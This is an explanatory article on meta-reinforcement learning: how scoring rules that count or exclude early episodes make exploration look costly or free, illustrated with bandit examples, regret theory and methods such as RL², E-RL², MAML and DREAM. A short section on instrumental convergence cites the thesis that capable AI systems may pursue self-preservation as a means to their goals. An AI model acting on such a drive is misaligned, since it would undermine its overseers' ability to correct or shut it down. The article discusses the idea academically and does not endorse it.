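# How reward scoring in meta-reinforcement learning makes exploration look costly or free

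## What is a meta-RL agent scored on?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment and receives a number, the reward, after each action. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward. RL has produced strong game players and robot controllers, but it learns slowly. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) pointed out that the leading Atari agents of the time needed nearly 40 days of nonstop play to master one game, while the human player in the comparison needed two hours. They attributed most of the gap to the agent starting each game with no background knowledge.

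In meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), researchers train a single agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new task from the same family within a few attempts. Learning a new task usually requires exploring, which takes time the agent could have used to earn reward. How the agent handles this tradeoff depends a good deal on the scoring. Some training setups add up every reward from the first step, while others give the agent practice attempts whose rewards do not count.

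### Tasks, episodes and trials

*A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) explains the setting with a robot chef. Every customer's kitchen has its own layout, and much of what the robot needs, such as pots, spices and utensils, is out of sight in cabinets, on high shelves or in drawers. Training from scratch in each home would take too long, and a robot that starts out moving at random is dangerous, so the manufacturer trains it beforehand in many kitchens.

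Each kitchen is a task, formally a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, and a rule that assigns rewards. The kitchens typically share their states and actions but differ in their transition probabilities and rewards. An episode is one attempt at cooking, from a starting position to the end of the allotted time. The robot then returns to a starting position in the same kitchen and tries again. All its episodes in one kitchen make up a trial, and the robot's memory carries over from each episode to the next.

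The robot learns at two speeds. In the inner loop, it adapts to one kitchen within a trial. For example, after finding the pots in the left-hand cabinet, it goes straight there the next time. In the outer loop, training changes the weights of the robot's neural network across trials so that it adapts better. The outer loop can teach the robot that opening cabinets is a good way to find the pots, but not where a particular customer keeps them.

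### RL² step by step

Duan and colleagues' method, RL² (short for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning"), is the simplest version of this scheme. The agent is a recurrent neural network. It has a hidden state, which is a list of numbers that it carries from one time step to the next and can use as memory.

1. The training program draws a task at random and clears the hidden state.
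2. At every step the network receives the current state, its own previous action, the reward that followed, and a flag that marks the end of an episode.
3. From these inputs and the old hidden state, the network computes a new hidden state and a probability for each possible action. The agent acts on those probabilities.
4. When an episode ends, the environment resets but the hidden state does not.
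5. When the trial ends, the program wipes the hidden state and draws a new task.
6. After a batch of trials, an ordinary RL algorithm adjusts the network's weights to raise the total discounted reward of the whole trial.

The weights stay fixed during a trial, so the agent has to store whatever it learns about a kitchen in its hidden state. The agent receives reward as an input, which gives it evidence about which task it is in, but reward is also the score that determines how the outer loop changes the weights. A designer can give the agent the reward as an input without counting it in the score, which is how practice episodes work.

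The review *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the need to explore as implicit in the objective, although nothing in the recipe mentions exploration. An agent that has to do well over several episodes does better if it works out early what kind of task it faces.

In one of the original experiments, for example, Duan and colleagues placed the agent in a randomly generated maze with a hidden target. The agent gained 1 point for reaching the target, lost 0.04 for each time step, and lost a further 0.001 each time it bumped into a wall. It had two episodes in the same maze. On 1,000 test mazes of the smaller size, its successful routes averaged 52.4 steps in the first episode and 39.1 in the second, and in 91.7% of the mazes the second route was no longer than the first. The agent had evidently carried over some information from the first episode, though it occasionally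 forgot the target and searched all over again.

Their bandit experiments show that training can fail to find the better strategy even when the objective favours exploration. A bandit problem is a row of slot machines ("arms") with unknown payout rates, and the player has a fixed number of pulls. With 5 arms and 10 pulls, RL² averaged a total reward of 6.7. A greedy rule, which always pulls the arm with the best record so far, averaged 6.6, so RL²'s score is poor evidence of any skill at exploring. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, there was more to gain from exploring. The greedy rule averaged 402.8, RL² averaged 438.9, and an approximation to the Gittins index, a classical method designed for such problems, averaged 463.7. RL² had closed about three fifths of the gap between the greedy rule and the Gittins method. When the researchers trained the same network to imitate the Gittins method, it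 performed equally well, so the network could represent the better strategy but the outer loop had failed to find it.

### The objective, symbol by symbol

Beck and colleagues state the goal of meta-RL in a form that covers both ways of scoring. Written out episode by episode, it is:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M} \sim p(\mathcal{M})}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D} \mid f_\theta, \mathcal{M}}\left[\,\sum_{j=K}^{H-1} G(\tau_j)\right], \qquad G(\tau_j) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t r_t$$

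It is easiest to read from the inside out.

- $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ of an episode, and $T$ is the episode's length.
- $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.
- $\tau_j$ is episode number $j$ of the trial, and $G(\tau_j)$ is its return, the discounted sum of its rewards.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the record of the whole trial. $H$ is the number of episodes in it.
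- $K$ is the index of the first episode whose return counts. Numbering starts at 0, so the last episode is number $H-1$.
- $f_\theta$ is the inner loop, the procedure that turns experience into behaviour, and $\theta$ stands for the weights that the outer loop adjusts.
- $\mathcal{M}$ is a task, and $p(\mathcal{M})$ is the distribution that supplies the tasks. The two $\mathbb{E}$ signs are averages, the outer one over tasks and the inner one over the ways a trial in a given task can turn out.

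The objective is to maximize the total return from episode K to the end of the trial, averaged across the whole family of tasks.

With K = 0, every reward counts toward the agent's score from the first step. RL² is scored this way, except that it continues discounting through the trial, while the survey's formula restarts it in every episode. The later rewards that exploration might bring therefore count for less. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Duan and colleagues used, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one.

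With K = 1, the first episode is a free exploration episode. The agent may remember what happened in it, but the episode's return is left out of the sum. Beck and colleagues give the example of MAML (Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning), which in its simplest form has K = 1 and H = 2. The agent plays one episode with its initial weights, the inner loop uses that episode to make one small update to the weights, and only the second episode is scored. At the largest setting, K = H − 1, only the last episode is scored. In a two-episode trial, this is the same as K = 1.

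The score depends heavily on K, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose one robot spends its first episode searching the cupboards and earns returns of 0, 6 and 8 over three episodes. A second robot immediately cooks with whatever is on the counter and earns 5 in each episode.

| Scoring rule | Episodes that count | Searches first (0, 6, 8) | Cooks at once (5, 5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
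| K = 0 | all three | 14 | 15 |
| K = 1 | second and third | 14 | 10 |
| K = 2 | third only | 8 | 5 |

Each robot behaves the same way in every row, but the outer loop would favour cooking at once under the first rule and searching under the other two. The result also depends on the length of the trial. With a fourth episode, in which the robots earn 8 and 5 again, searching scores higher even at K = 0, by 22 to 20.

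Beck and colleagues expect the same kind of difference in real behaviour. A chef with free episodes might search every drawer and the pantry before it starts to cook. A chef scored from the start would look for utensils while a pot of water boils, and might settle for worse ones. They add that a free period encourages risk-taking, which wastes training resources when the risks go wrong. The right value of K depends on where the agent learns. A robot with an afternoon to itself in a test kitchen has a free period, but a robot learning in a customer's home does not if breakages matter from the first day.

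### Competing names for the two settings

The vocabulary is inconsistent, which makes papers easy to misread. Beck and colleagues count the free episodes before scoring begins, K, as "shots", so they call behaviour under K = 0 "zero-shot" and settings with free episodes "few-shot". But they also use "few-shot" more loosely for any method that adapts within a handful of episodes, including RL², even though its K is 0.

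Norman and Clune (2023), in *First-Explore, then Exploit*, prefer the terms "cumulative-reward" and "final-episode-reward" meta-RL, and say in a footnote that these correspond to the survey's zero-shot and few-shot. Cumulative-reward matches zero-shot exactly, but final-episode-reward matches few-shot only roughly, because it scores only the last episode (K = H − 1), while a few-shot setup may score several episodes after the free ones.

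Papers also use different letters for the same quantity. The number of episodes in a trial is K in the 2026 review, H in the survey by Beck and colleagues, and n in the paper by Duan and colleagues. The survey uses K for the number of free episodes, so a reader who applied that definition to the review would wrongly conclude that RL² gives its agent K free episodes, when it gives none. With any paper, it is safest to ignore the label and check which episodes enter the sum.

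Both settings remain in use, and *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes them both. In the first, the agent is scored on its cumulative return over its first k attempts at a new task, so it may give up some early performance to learn something that improves later attempts. In the second, the agent has k unscored episodes to explore, and scoring starts at attempt k + 1. In the survey's notation, the first setting is K = 0 with H = k, and the second is K = k. One of the paper's baselines is a variant of RL², which was introduced ten years earlier.

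The title of Grigsby and colleagues' paper uses "zero-shot" in yet another sense. In zero-shot RL, as they use the term, an agent first trains without any rewards and later adapts to a new objective with no further training. The agent normally needs a large set of reward-labelled examples of the new objective before it can begin, so, as they acknowledge, it does not fit the usual idea of zero-shot performance, which is doing well on the first attempt with no prior data.

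They also draw a distinction, which doesn't depend on K, between agents that learn for themselves when to explore and agents whose designer decides. Their own system, MetaBFM, lets the designer decide, through a setting that a user can adjust to favour exploration in early episodes and earning reward in later ones. In a grid world with sparse rewards, policies that explored more learned more about the task, and could then outperform a policy set to pure exploitation throughout.

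### Exploration as a means to an end

An agent pursues a terminal aim for its own sake and an instrumental aim because it helps with something else. For most people, finding their car keys is an instrumental aim, because they want to drive somewhere.

The distinction matters in AI safety because of an argument about what very capable systems would do. Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain intermediate aims because those aims improve their chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations. Self-preservation is one example, since an agent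 that continues to exist can keep working on its goal, whatever the goal is. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a psychological tug, and he noted that people file tax returns because it serves their purposes, without having a drive to do it.

Information looks like a natural candidate for an instrumental aim, and meta-RL offers a small, measurable case. The nearest thing an RL² agent has to a terminal aim is reward, and its objective contains no term for knowledge. If the robot passes up a meal it could have cooked, opens cupboards instead, and then cooks better meals for the rest of the trial, the search is instrumental because it gave up immediate reward and was worth doing only for the later meals. The behaviour can therefore be read as a small example of what Omohundro and Bostrom had in mind, though how far it supports a thesis about many goals and far more capable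 agents is disputed.

Two results, one theoretical and one experimental, make this reading more than a verbal analogy. Beck and colleagues note that the best possible policy under K = 0 reduces only the uncertainty whose removal raises future returns. A chef, for example, has no reason to study the decorations on the wall. In *Exploitation Is All You Need... for Exploration*, Rentschler and Roberts (2025) trained agents on bandits and grid worlds with no bonus for exploring. The agents still sought information, provided that the environment had regularities that made past experience useful and that the agents had a memory to store it in. When the researchers removed either one, the exploration vanished, as one would expect if the agents explored only to earn more reward later.

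By contrast, MetaBFM's exploration mode gives the agent an extra reward for reaching new states. If the agent gave up ordinary reward to explore in this mode, that would show little about instrumental behaviour.

The value of K determines only whether reward lost during exploration lowers the score. The missed meal lowers the score when K = 0 but not when K = 1, even though the better meals of later episodes may be the only thing that trained the robot to search. The lack of a recorded loss is therefore no evidence that later reward played no part in training, and a recorded loss doesn't prove that it did, since a clumsy robot also loses early reward.

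## When does gathering information cost anything?

The cost of exploring is the expected reward that an agent gives up, relative to a benchmark, on actions that yield useful information. The natural benchmark is the no-information comparator, the best policy that ignores what its actions could reveal. It takes whichever action looks best on current knowledge and never gives up reward to learn something. The definition counts only actions that yield useful information because an agent can also lose early reward through clumsiness.

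Even with a fixed comparator, whether gathering information reduces reward depends on the period over which reward is summed. The same behaviour can lose reward over one step, lose less over an episode and gain reward over the whole trial.

### A worked example with five pulls

Suppose an agent gets five pulls in a two-armed bandit problem. The safe arm always gives a reward of 0.5. The uncertain arm gives 1 on every pull in 30% of tasks and 0 on every pull in the rest. The agent has these odds, which it could have learned in the outer loop, but no information about which kind of task it is in.

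The uncertain arm is worth 0.3 per pull on current knowledge, so the comparator pulls the safe arm five times and earns 2.5. An exploring agent tries the uncertain arm first, and one pull reveals what it pays. If it pays 1, the agent stays with it and finishes with 5, and if it pays 0, the agent switches to the safe arm and finishes with 2. On average the agent earns 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 2 = 2.9.

To bring episodes into it, suppose that the first two pulls make up one episode and the last three another.

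| What one adds up | Explores first | Comparator | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pull | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| First episode (two pulls) | 0.95 | 1.0 | −0.05 |
| Second episode (three pulls) | 1.95 | 1.5 | +0.45 |
| Whole trial | 2.9 | 2.5 | +0.4 |

So the explorer earns 0.2 less on the first pull but 0.4 more in total. A graph of reward per pull would show the early dip, while a table of total returns would show only that the explorer did better. The dip can also disappear for a reason as trivial as episode length. If the first episode had three pulls instead of two, the explorer would earn 1.6 in it against the comparator's 1.5, and a graph of reward per episode would show no dip.

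These figures are averages over tasks. The explorer finishes 0.5 behind the comparator in 70% of tasks and 2.5 ahead in 30%. Someone watching a single trial would therefore most likely see the explorer lose reward and get nothing for it.

The gain comes from the four later pulls. An agent that knows which kind of task it is in earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65 per pull on average, compared with 0.5 for an agent that doesn't know. The difference is 0.15 per pull, or 0.6 over four pulls. This is the value of the information, and it is also the most that an agent should give up to get it. Here the agent gives up 0.2 and keeps the remaining 0.4. (Some experiments charge language-model agents an explicit fee for information, which allows a direct comparison with a ceiling of this kind.)

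An agent can sometimes gather useful information without giving up any reward, even when every reward counts toward its score. If the uncertain arm gave a reward in 60% of tasks, it would have the higher expected reward given what the agent knows, and the comparator would pull it first too. The agent would then learn which task it was in as a by-product of earning reward.

### What changes when the first pull is unscored

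If the score in the 30% version leaves out the first pull, the explorer scores 2.6 on the remaining four pulls and the comparator scores 2.0. In the meta-RL objective, this corresponds to treating each pull as an episode and setting K = 1. The explorer still gives up 0.2 on the first pull, but the score doesn't include that loss.

With five pulls, exploring first is the better policy under either scoring rule, so the rule affects only how exploration looks in the results. In shorter trials, the rule can also change which policy is better.

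| Pulls in the trial | First pull scored: explore / play safe | First pull unscored: explore / play safe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.95 / 1.0 | 0.65 / 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.6 / 1.5 | 1.3 / 1.0 |
| 5 | 2.9 / 2.5 | 2.6 / 2.0 |

With two pulls, the agent can use the information only once, so it is worth 0.15, less than the 0.2 of reward given up to get it. An ideal agent therefore plays safe if the first pull counts and explores if it doesn't. With three pulls, the information is worth 0.3, and exploring is better under both rules. But if the first pull counts and the discount factor is below about 0.76, playing safe is better again in the three-pull trial.

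This makes it harder to compare agents trained under the two scoring rules. If the agent whose first pull isn't scored explores and the other doesn't, the second agent's training may have failed, or not exploring may be the best policy under its rule. Telling which is true requires working out the best policy under each rule.

### Good's argument that free information cannot hurt

In the example the information is worth 0.6, and under ideal conditions its value could never be negative. The statistician I. J. Good proved this in a 1967 note, "On the Principle of Total Evidence". *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the problem Good addressed to the philosopher A. J. Ayer. Some philosophers held that a probability is a logical relation between a statement and a body of evidence. On that view a probability based on little evidence is as correct as one based on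 a lot, and Ayer asked why anyone should prefer to act on the one with more evidence. Good answered that acting on more evidence has an expected payoff at least as high. Others had found versions of the argument earlier, including Frank Ramsey in an unpublished note, Janina Hosiasson in 1931 and L. J. Savage in 1954.

The bandit example is enough for a short proof. Suppose the agent has one pull left and can first see, with no loss of reward, what the uncertain arm would return.

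1. Without looking, the agent has to pick one arm for both kinds of task. The safe arm is worth 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.5 and the uncertain arm 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The agent adds up each arm's prospects and takes the larger sum, 0.5.
2. If it looks, it can pick the better arm for each kind of task separately. It gets 0.3 × 1 from the tasks in which the uncertain arm pays and 0.7 × 0.5 from the rest, or 0.65 in all.
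3. Looking therefore swaps the order of two operations. The agent takes the best option in each case and then adds, where before it added and then took the best.

In general,

$$\sum_k \max_j f(j,k) \;\ge\; \max_j \sum_k f(j,k),$$

where $f(j,k)$ is the probability of observing result $k$ multiplied by the expected utility of action $j$ given that result. The inequality holds because an informed agent always has the option of doing what it would have done anyway. The two sides are equal when a single action is best whatever the result. If the uncertain arm could never pay more than 0.4, for example, no observation would lure the agent away from the safe arm, and looking would be worth nothing.

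Good's conditions for a free observation are stricter than they look, so an unscored pull may not meet them. Ahmed and Salow point out in *Don't Look Now* that "free" has to rule out losing time and opportunities as well as money. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, lists several further assumptions, including that the observation leaves the world and the available actions unchanged. His counterexample is a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until the crucial moment and lights it to make sure it is dry.

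Good's theorem also assumes Savage's version of expected utility, in which an action and the state of the world together fix the outcome. Skyrms shows that the theorem fails in evidential decision theory, which judges an action partly by what it would be evidence for. The counterexample is a variant of Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave a visible $1,000 alone. An evidential decision theorist would turn down a free peek into the closed box, because after peeking they would take both prizes whatever they saw, and taking both is evidence that the closed box is empty.

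The assumption that matters most for trained agents is that the agent is certain it will use the information correctly, by updating its beliefs with Bayes' rule and then choosing the best action. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that nobody should be certain of this, and shows that an agent that doubts its own updating can be rationally required to refuse free and relevant information.

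Suppose that in a fraction m of trials of the five-pull problem, the agent draws the wrong conclusion from its first pull and never corrects it, so it stays with an arm that gave no reward or abandons one that gave 1. Each such error loses it 2 points on average over the four later pulls, so the explorer's expected total falls from 2.9 to 2.9 − 2m. Exploring then beats playing safe only if m is below 20%. If the first pull is unscored, the explorer's expected total is 2.6 − 2m, against 2.0 for playing safe, and the threshold rises to 30%. Above that, exploring does worse than playing safe even though the first pull is unscored. An agent that is still bad at using what it finds can therefore make more errors and still gain from exploring when the first pull is unscored, which is one reason why agents scored from the first step can fail to learn to explore.

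Ahmed and Salow give a stranger counterexample, in which the agent reasons correctly from what it sees. Someone glances at an unmarked clock whose single hand can point to any of 60 positions, and can tell where it points only to within one position either way. They can buy a bet that the position is odd or a bet that it is even, each of which costs 60 cents and pays $1. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 as possibilities. Two of the three are even, so the bet on even looks worth buying, but it loses. The same thing happens at every position, so anyone who looks first is sure to lose 60 cents. The example assumes that people can receive evidence without knowing exactly what evidence they have received. Ahmed and Salow concede that this assumption is disputable, but they think the dispute is enough to show that Good's theorem is not a platitude.

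### Cumulative and simple regret

Good's theorem does not cover which observations to make when there are many to choose from, or how much reward to give up for them. Those are the central questions of bandit theory, which uses a different benchmark, a player who knows from the start which arm is best. Regret is the shortfall against that player. In the five-pull problem that player would earn 3.25 on average, so expected regret is 0.35 for the explorer and 0.75 for the agent that always plays safe. A policy that never explores can have high regret, so regret should not be read as the reward given up to explore.

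Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz (2008), in *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits*, compared two ways of measuring it. Let $\mu^*$ be the average payoff of the best arm, $I_t$ the arm pulled at time $t$, and $J_n$ the arm that the player recommends after $n$ pulls. Then

$$R_n = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(\mu^* - \mu_{I_t}\right) \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_n = \mu^* - \mu_{J_n}.$$

The first, cumulative regret, counts every pull, while the second, simple regret, counts only the quality of the final recommendation. Cumulative regret is the right measure in a trial of treatments for a severe disease, because each wrong treatment harms a patient. A cosmetics company testing formulas for a cream cares about simple regret, because it is concerned with the product it ends up selling. In meta-RL, cumulative regret corresponds to scoring from the first step, and simple regret to scoring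 only the last episode.

One might hope for an algorithm that does well on both measures, but Bubeck and colleagues proved that there is a conflict. If an algorithm guarantees cumulative regret of order $\varepsilon(n)$, then its expected simple regret is at least

$$\frac{\Delta}{2}\,e^{-D\,\varepsilon(n)},$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the best arm and the next best and $D$ is a constant that depends on the arms. The result covers problems with at least three arms that pay 0 or 1, all with different payout rates below 1, and it holds for at least one ordering of the arms. (Without that proviso, an algorithm that always pulled the first arm would be a counterexample whenever the first arm happened to be the best.) The smaller the cumulative regret, the larger the simple regret has to be.

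The proof relies on cases where the best arm gives no reward the first few times it is pulled. An algorithm designed to keep cumulative regret low will soon stop pulling that arm, and may never correct the mistake. The less it pulls arms that look poor, the more often this happens.

The best algorithms for cumulative regret pull each inferior arm a number of times that grows only logarithmically with n, so their simple regret shrinks no faster than a power of n. Pulling all the arms equally often is a poor way to earn reward, but it makes simple regret shrink exponentially with n. The survey *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) concludes that the two goals require different algorithms.

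However, this result applies to large n. With a small or moderate number of pulls, Bubeck and colleagues found that UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard algorithm for cumulative regret, can recommend better arms than equal sampling does. UCB adds a bonus to the average reward of each rarely tried arm, then pulls the arm with the highest total. Meta-RL trials are often short, so we can't tell from the theorem alone how differently agents should behave under the two scoring rules.

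*Optimizing Adaptive Experiments* (Qin and Russo, 2024) brings a range of accounting rules between the two extremes into one model. An experimenter tries treatments on one person after another, and can stop at any time and give everyone else the treatment that looks best. The model has one set of costs for the experiment and another for what follows. If both are equal to regret, the model reproduces Lai and Robbins's 1985 theory of the lowest achievable cumulative regret. If every trial has the same cost regardless of treatment, it reproduces the theory of best-arm identification, which aims to find the best treatment as quickly as possible.

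Qin and Russo found that in very large populations, the costs affect the best sampling plan only by changing the share of pulls that goes to the best arm. They do not affect how the remaining pulls are divided among the other arms, because the experimenter should sample so that the evidence against each inferior arm builds up at the same rate, which is a purely statistical requirement.

They warn that their theory doesn't apply when the population is small or experiments are expensive, because it may then be better to settle quickly for an inferior arm. The two-pull trial above is one such case. When the horizon is long, exploration is worthwhile under any of these accounting rules, and the costs affect only how much to explore. When the horizon is short, they can determine whether to explore at all.

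### A free phase before regret counts

*On the Benefits of Free Exploration for Regret Minimization in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Hou, Zhong and Tan, 2026) studies the closest bandit counterpart to a free exploration episode. The player has T pulls. Regret doesn't count during the first $T_{\mathrm{FE}}$ of them, but the player uses their results in later pulls. If $T_{\mathrm{FE}}$ is 0, this is the ordinary cumulative regret problem. If it is T − 1, only the last pull counts, and the problem becomes simple regret. One example in the paper is a delivery robot whose engineers test several controllers in a laboratory before deploying it.

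A free phase does not reduce the amount of evidence that the player needs. Hou and colleagues proved that over the whole horizon, free phase included, the expected number of pulls of each inferior arm i still has to reach about

$$\frac{\ln T}{D_{\mathrm{kl}}(\nu_i,\nu_1)}.$$

Here $\ln T$ is the natural logarithm of the total number of pulls, which grows very slowly: it is 9.2 for 10,000 pulls and 13.8 for a million. $D_{\mathrm{kl}}(\nu_i,\nu_1)$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the rewards of arm i and those of the best arm. It measures how much evidence an average pull of arm i provides that its rewards do not come from the best arm's distribution. For arms that pay 1 with probabilities a and b, and 0 otherwise, it is

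$$d(a,b) = a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

If two arms are nearly alike, the divergence is close to zero and it takes many pulls to tell them apart. The bound holds for every "consistent" policy, one whose regret grows more slowly than any positive power of T on every problem in the class. A policy that sampled arm i less than the bound requires would miss too much reward to be consistent on other problems where arm i is best.

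The free phase changes how many of the required pulls count toward the player's score. For example, suppose three arms give a reward with probabilities 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and T is 10,000. The formula is exact only in the limit of large T, so the figures are approximate.

| Inferior arm | Loss per pull | KL divergence | Pulls needed | Regret if all of them count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pays with probability 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.020 | 451 | 45 |
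| Pays with probability 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.335 | 28 | 11 |

If the player now gets 100 free pulls, each one can replace a later pull of the same arm that would have counted. A free pull of the worst arm therefore saves 0.4 points of regret, and a free pull of the middling arm saves 0.1. Free pulls beyond an arm's quota save nothing, so the best plan is to pull the worst arm 28 times and use the other 72 pulls on the middling one. This saves about 18 points, compared with 10 if all 100 pulls go to the middling arm.

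This is why the ideal strategy in the free phase is to sample the worst arms first. A player who followed it would earn very low rewards early on, but none of this would be recorded as a loss.

The ideal plan assumes that the player already knows which arms are worst, but a real player has to find out. UFE, the algorithm Hou and colleagues propose for the free phase, starts by sampling all the arms equally. When an arm's average falls clearly below the leader's, UFE keeps pulling that arm until it reaches its estimated quota. Standard algorithms for finding the best arm instead drop an arm as soon as it looks inferior. That makes sense if the game ends with a recommendation, but here the player would have to return to the dropped arm after the free phase, when pulls count toward the score.

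How much a free phase helps depends on its size relative to ln T. A fixed number of free pulls makes no difference in the long run, because the number of required pulls keeps growing with T. If the free budget grows faster than ln T, the player can identify the best arm so reliably that regret stops growing. Hou and colleagues found three regimes for budgets that grow in proportion to ln T. They worked these out in most detail for problems with only two types of arm, good and bad, where arms are identical within each type.

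- With a very small budget, the player can't yet tell the good arms from the bad. UFE spreads its pulls over all of them, so many of the free pulls go to good arms and save nothing, and regret falls slowly as the budget grows. Below a certain size, no algorithm at all can reliably save a fixed share (more than half) of what the ideal plan would save.
- With a moderate budget, the player spends some pulls on identifying the good arms and the rest on the bad ones. Every additional free pull goes to a bad arm, and regret falls in a straight line.
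- Once the budget covers the quotas of all the bad arms, plus the pulls needed to identify the good ones, almost all the regret disappears.

In the second and third regimes, UFE performs close to the limits that the paper proves for all reliable algorithms, but the paper has no such limit for very small budgets.

Their simulations support exploring differently when pulls are free. In one test with ten arms, they ran KL-UCB, a standard algorithm for minimizing cumulative regret, from the first pull but didn't count the regret from the free phase. This lowered the counted regret. Sampling all the arms equally during the free phase lowered it further, and UFE lowered it the most.

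Equal sampling worked well when nine arms were equally bad, but it did no better than KL-UCB in a second test, where four arms were nearly as good as the best (averages of 0.85 against 0.9) and five were far worse (0.1). By the formula above, each near-best arm needs 256 times as many pulls as each bad one, so equal sampling uses many of the free pulls on bad arms that have already been sampled enough.

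All of these results assume that the arms give the same rewards during the free phase as they do afterwards. Hou and colleagues note that free exploration becomes less valuable as the rewards in the two phases differ more, and that if they differ too much, what the player learned in the free phase is useless.

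## How do free exploration episodes work, and which costs remain?

A designer who makes an exploration episode free still has to decide what, if anything, trains the agent's behaviour in that episode. Later rewards can do it, through cross-episode credit, or the designer can add a separate reward for finding things out. There are therefore three choices to make about any exploration episode:

1. whether the reward earned in it counts toward the score
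2. whether rewards from later episodes reinforce the actions taken in it
3. whether the agent receives a reward for information itself.

A robot chef with a free first episode might search the cupboards because searching led to better meals in past trials, or because the designer gave it a point for every cupboard it opened. Its recorded returns could look the same in both cases.

Published systems combine these choices in different ways. *Some Considerations on Learning to Explore via Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Stadie, Yang and colleagues, 2018) modified RL² and MAML to make better use of free episodes, creating E-RL² and E-MAML. *Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (Liu, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) introduced DREAM, which trains one policy to explore and another to earn reward. *MetaCURE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2020)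 also trained two policies, but gave the exploring one a different reward. *Causal Reasoning from Meta-reinforcement Learning* (Dasgupta, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduced a task in which an agent experiments for four steps and then answers a question.

| System | Does reward earned while exploring count? | Do later scored rewards reinforce exploratory actions? | Does the agent get a reward for information? |
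|---|---|---|---|
| RL² | Yes | Yes | No |
| E-RL² | No | Yes | No |
| MAML (original version) | No | No, the estimator omits this effect | No |
| E-MAML | No | Yes | No |
| DREAM | No | No, but they determine which information is worth finding | Yes |
| MetaCURE | Not in the final score, but it helps train the exploration policy | No | Yes |
| Causal-reasoning task | Yes, but the only reward available is a penalty for illegal actions | Yes | No |

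### E-RL² and the masked return

E-RL² uses the same kind of network as RL² and differs only in the score. In each task, the agent plays a few episodes that Stadie and colleagues call Explore-rollouts, followed by some Exploit-rollouts. The network receives every reward as an input in both, but when the training program works out how to adjust the weights, it sets the rewards from the Explore-rollouts to zero:

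$$R(x_i) = \sum_{j=i}^{T} \gamma^j\, r_j\, \chi_E(x_j)$$

Here $R(x_i)$ is the return that the program assigns to step $i$, $T$ is the last step of the trial, and $r_j$ is the reward at step $j$. The mask $\chi_E(x_j)$ is 0 if step $j$ is in an Explore-rollout and 1 if it is in an Exploit-rollout.

The five-pull bandit problem shows how the mask affects training. Suppose the first two pulls are an Explore-rollout and the last three an Exploit-rollout, with no discounting. The return assigned to the first pull is then:

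| | Uncertain arm pays 1 (30% of tasks) | Uncertain arm pays 0 (70% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| All rewards count: explore / play safe | 5 / 2.5 | 2 / 2.5 |
| Masked: explore / play safe | 3 / 1.5 | 1.5 / 1.5 |

When every reward counts, the agent has to learn the value of exploring from rewards that usually discourage it. With the mask, exploring never lowers a trial's score, provided the agent correctly uses what it finds.

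A drawback of the mask is that the formula assigns the same return to every step of an Explore-rollout, since every exploration reward is zero. If a robot opens nine empty cupboards and then the one with the pots, all ten actions get equal credit for the meal that follows, and only a comparison across many trials can show which of them mattered. Beck and colleagues note that masking makes reward sparser, but suggest that it helps when pursuing frequent, immediate rewards would otherwise keep the agent from exploring.

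### The credit missing from MAML

MAML's objective also excludes the reward from the first episode, but the original version of MAML did little to train the agent to use that episode well. In *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks* (2017), the agent updates its weights by policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if high reward followed them.

The initial weights affect the final return in two ways. They are the starting point for the update, and they also determine how the agent behaves in its first episodes, and so what data it has to learn from. The original estimator took only the first effect into account. E-MAML includes both:

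$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau^i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_{U(\theta,\bar\tau^i)}(\tau^i) \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\tau^i)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\bar\tau^i)$$

In this formula, $\bar\tau^i$ is what happened during exploration, $U(\theta,\bar\tau^i)$ is the agent's weights after it has adapted to that experience, $\tau^i$ is what happened next, and $R(\tau^i)$ is the return from $\tau^i$. The gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction in which to change the initial weights $\theta$ to increase the quantity after it, and $\pi$ gives the probability of a sequence of actions under the weights in its subscript.

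The left-hand sum is MAML, which optimizes the initial weights so that the agent adapts well, taking the exploration data as given. The right-hand sum makes a sequence of exploratory actions more likely if the agent earns a high return after adapting. If opening the left-hand cabinet tends to lead to better meals later, this term reinforces opening it. The term doesn't include the reward earned during exploration.

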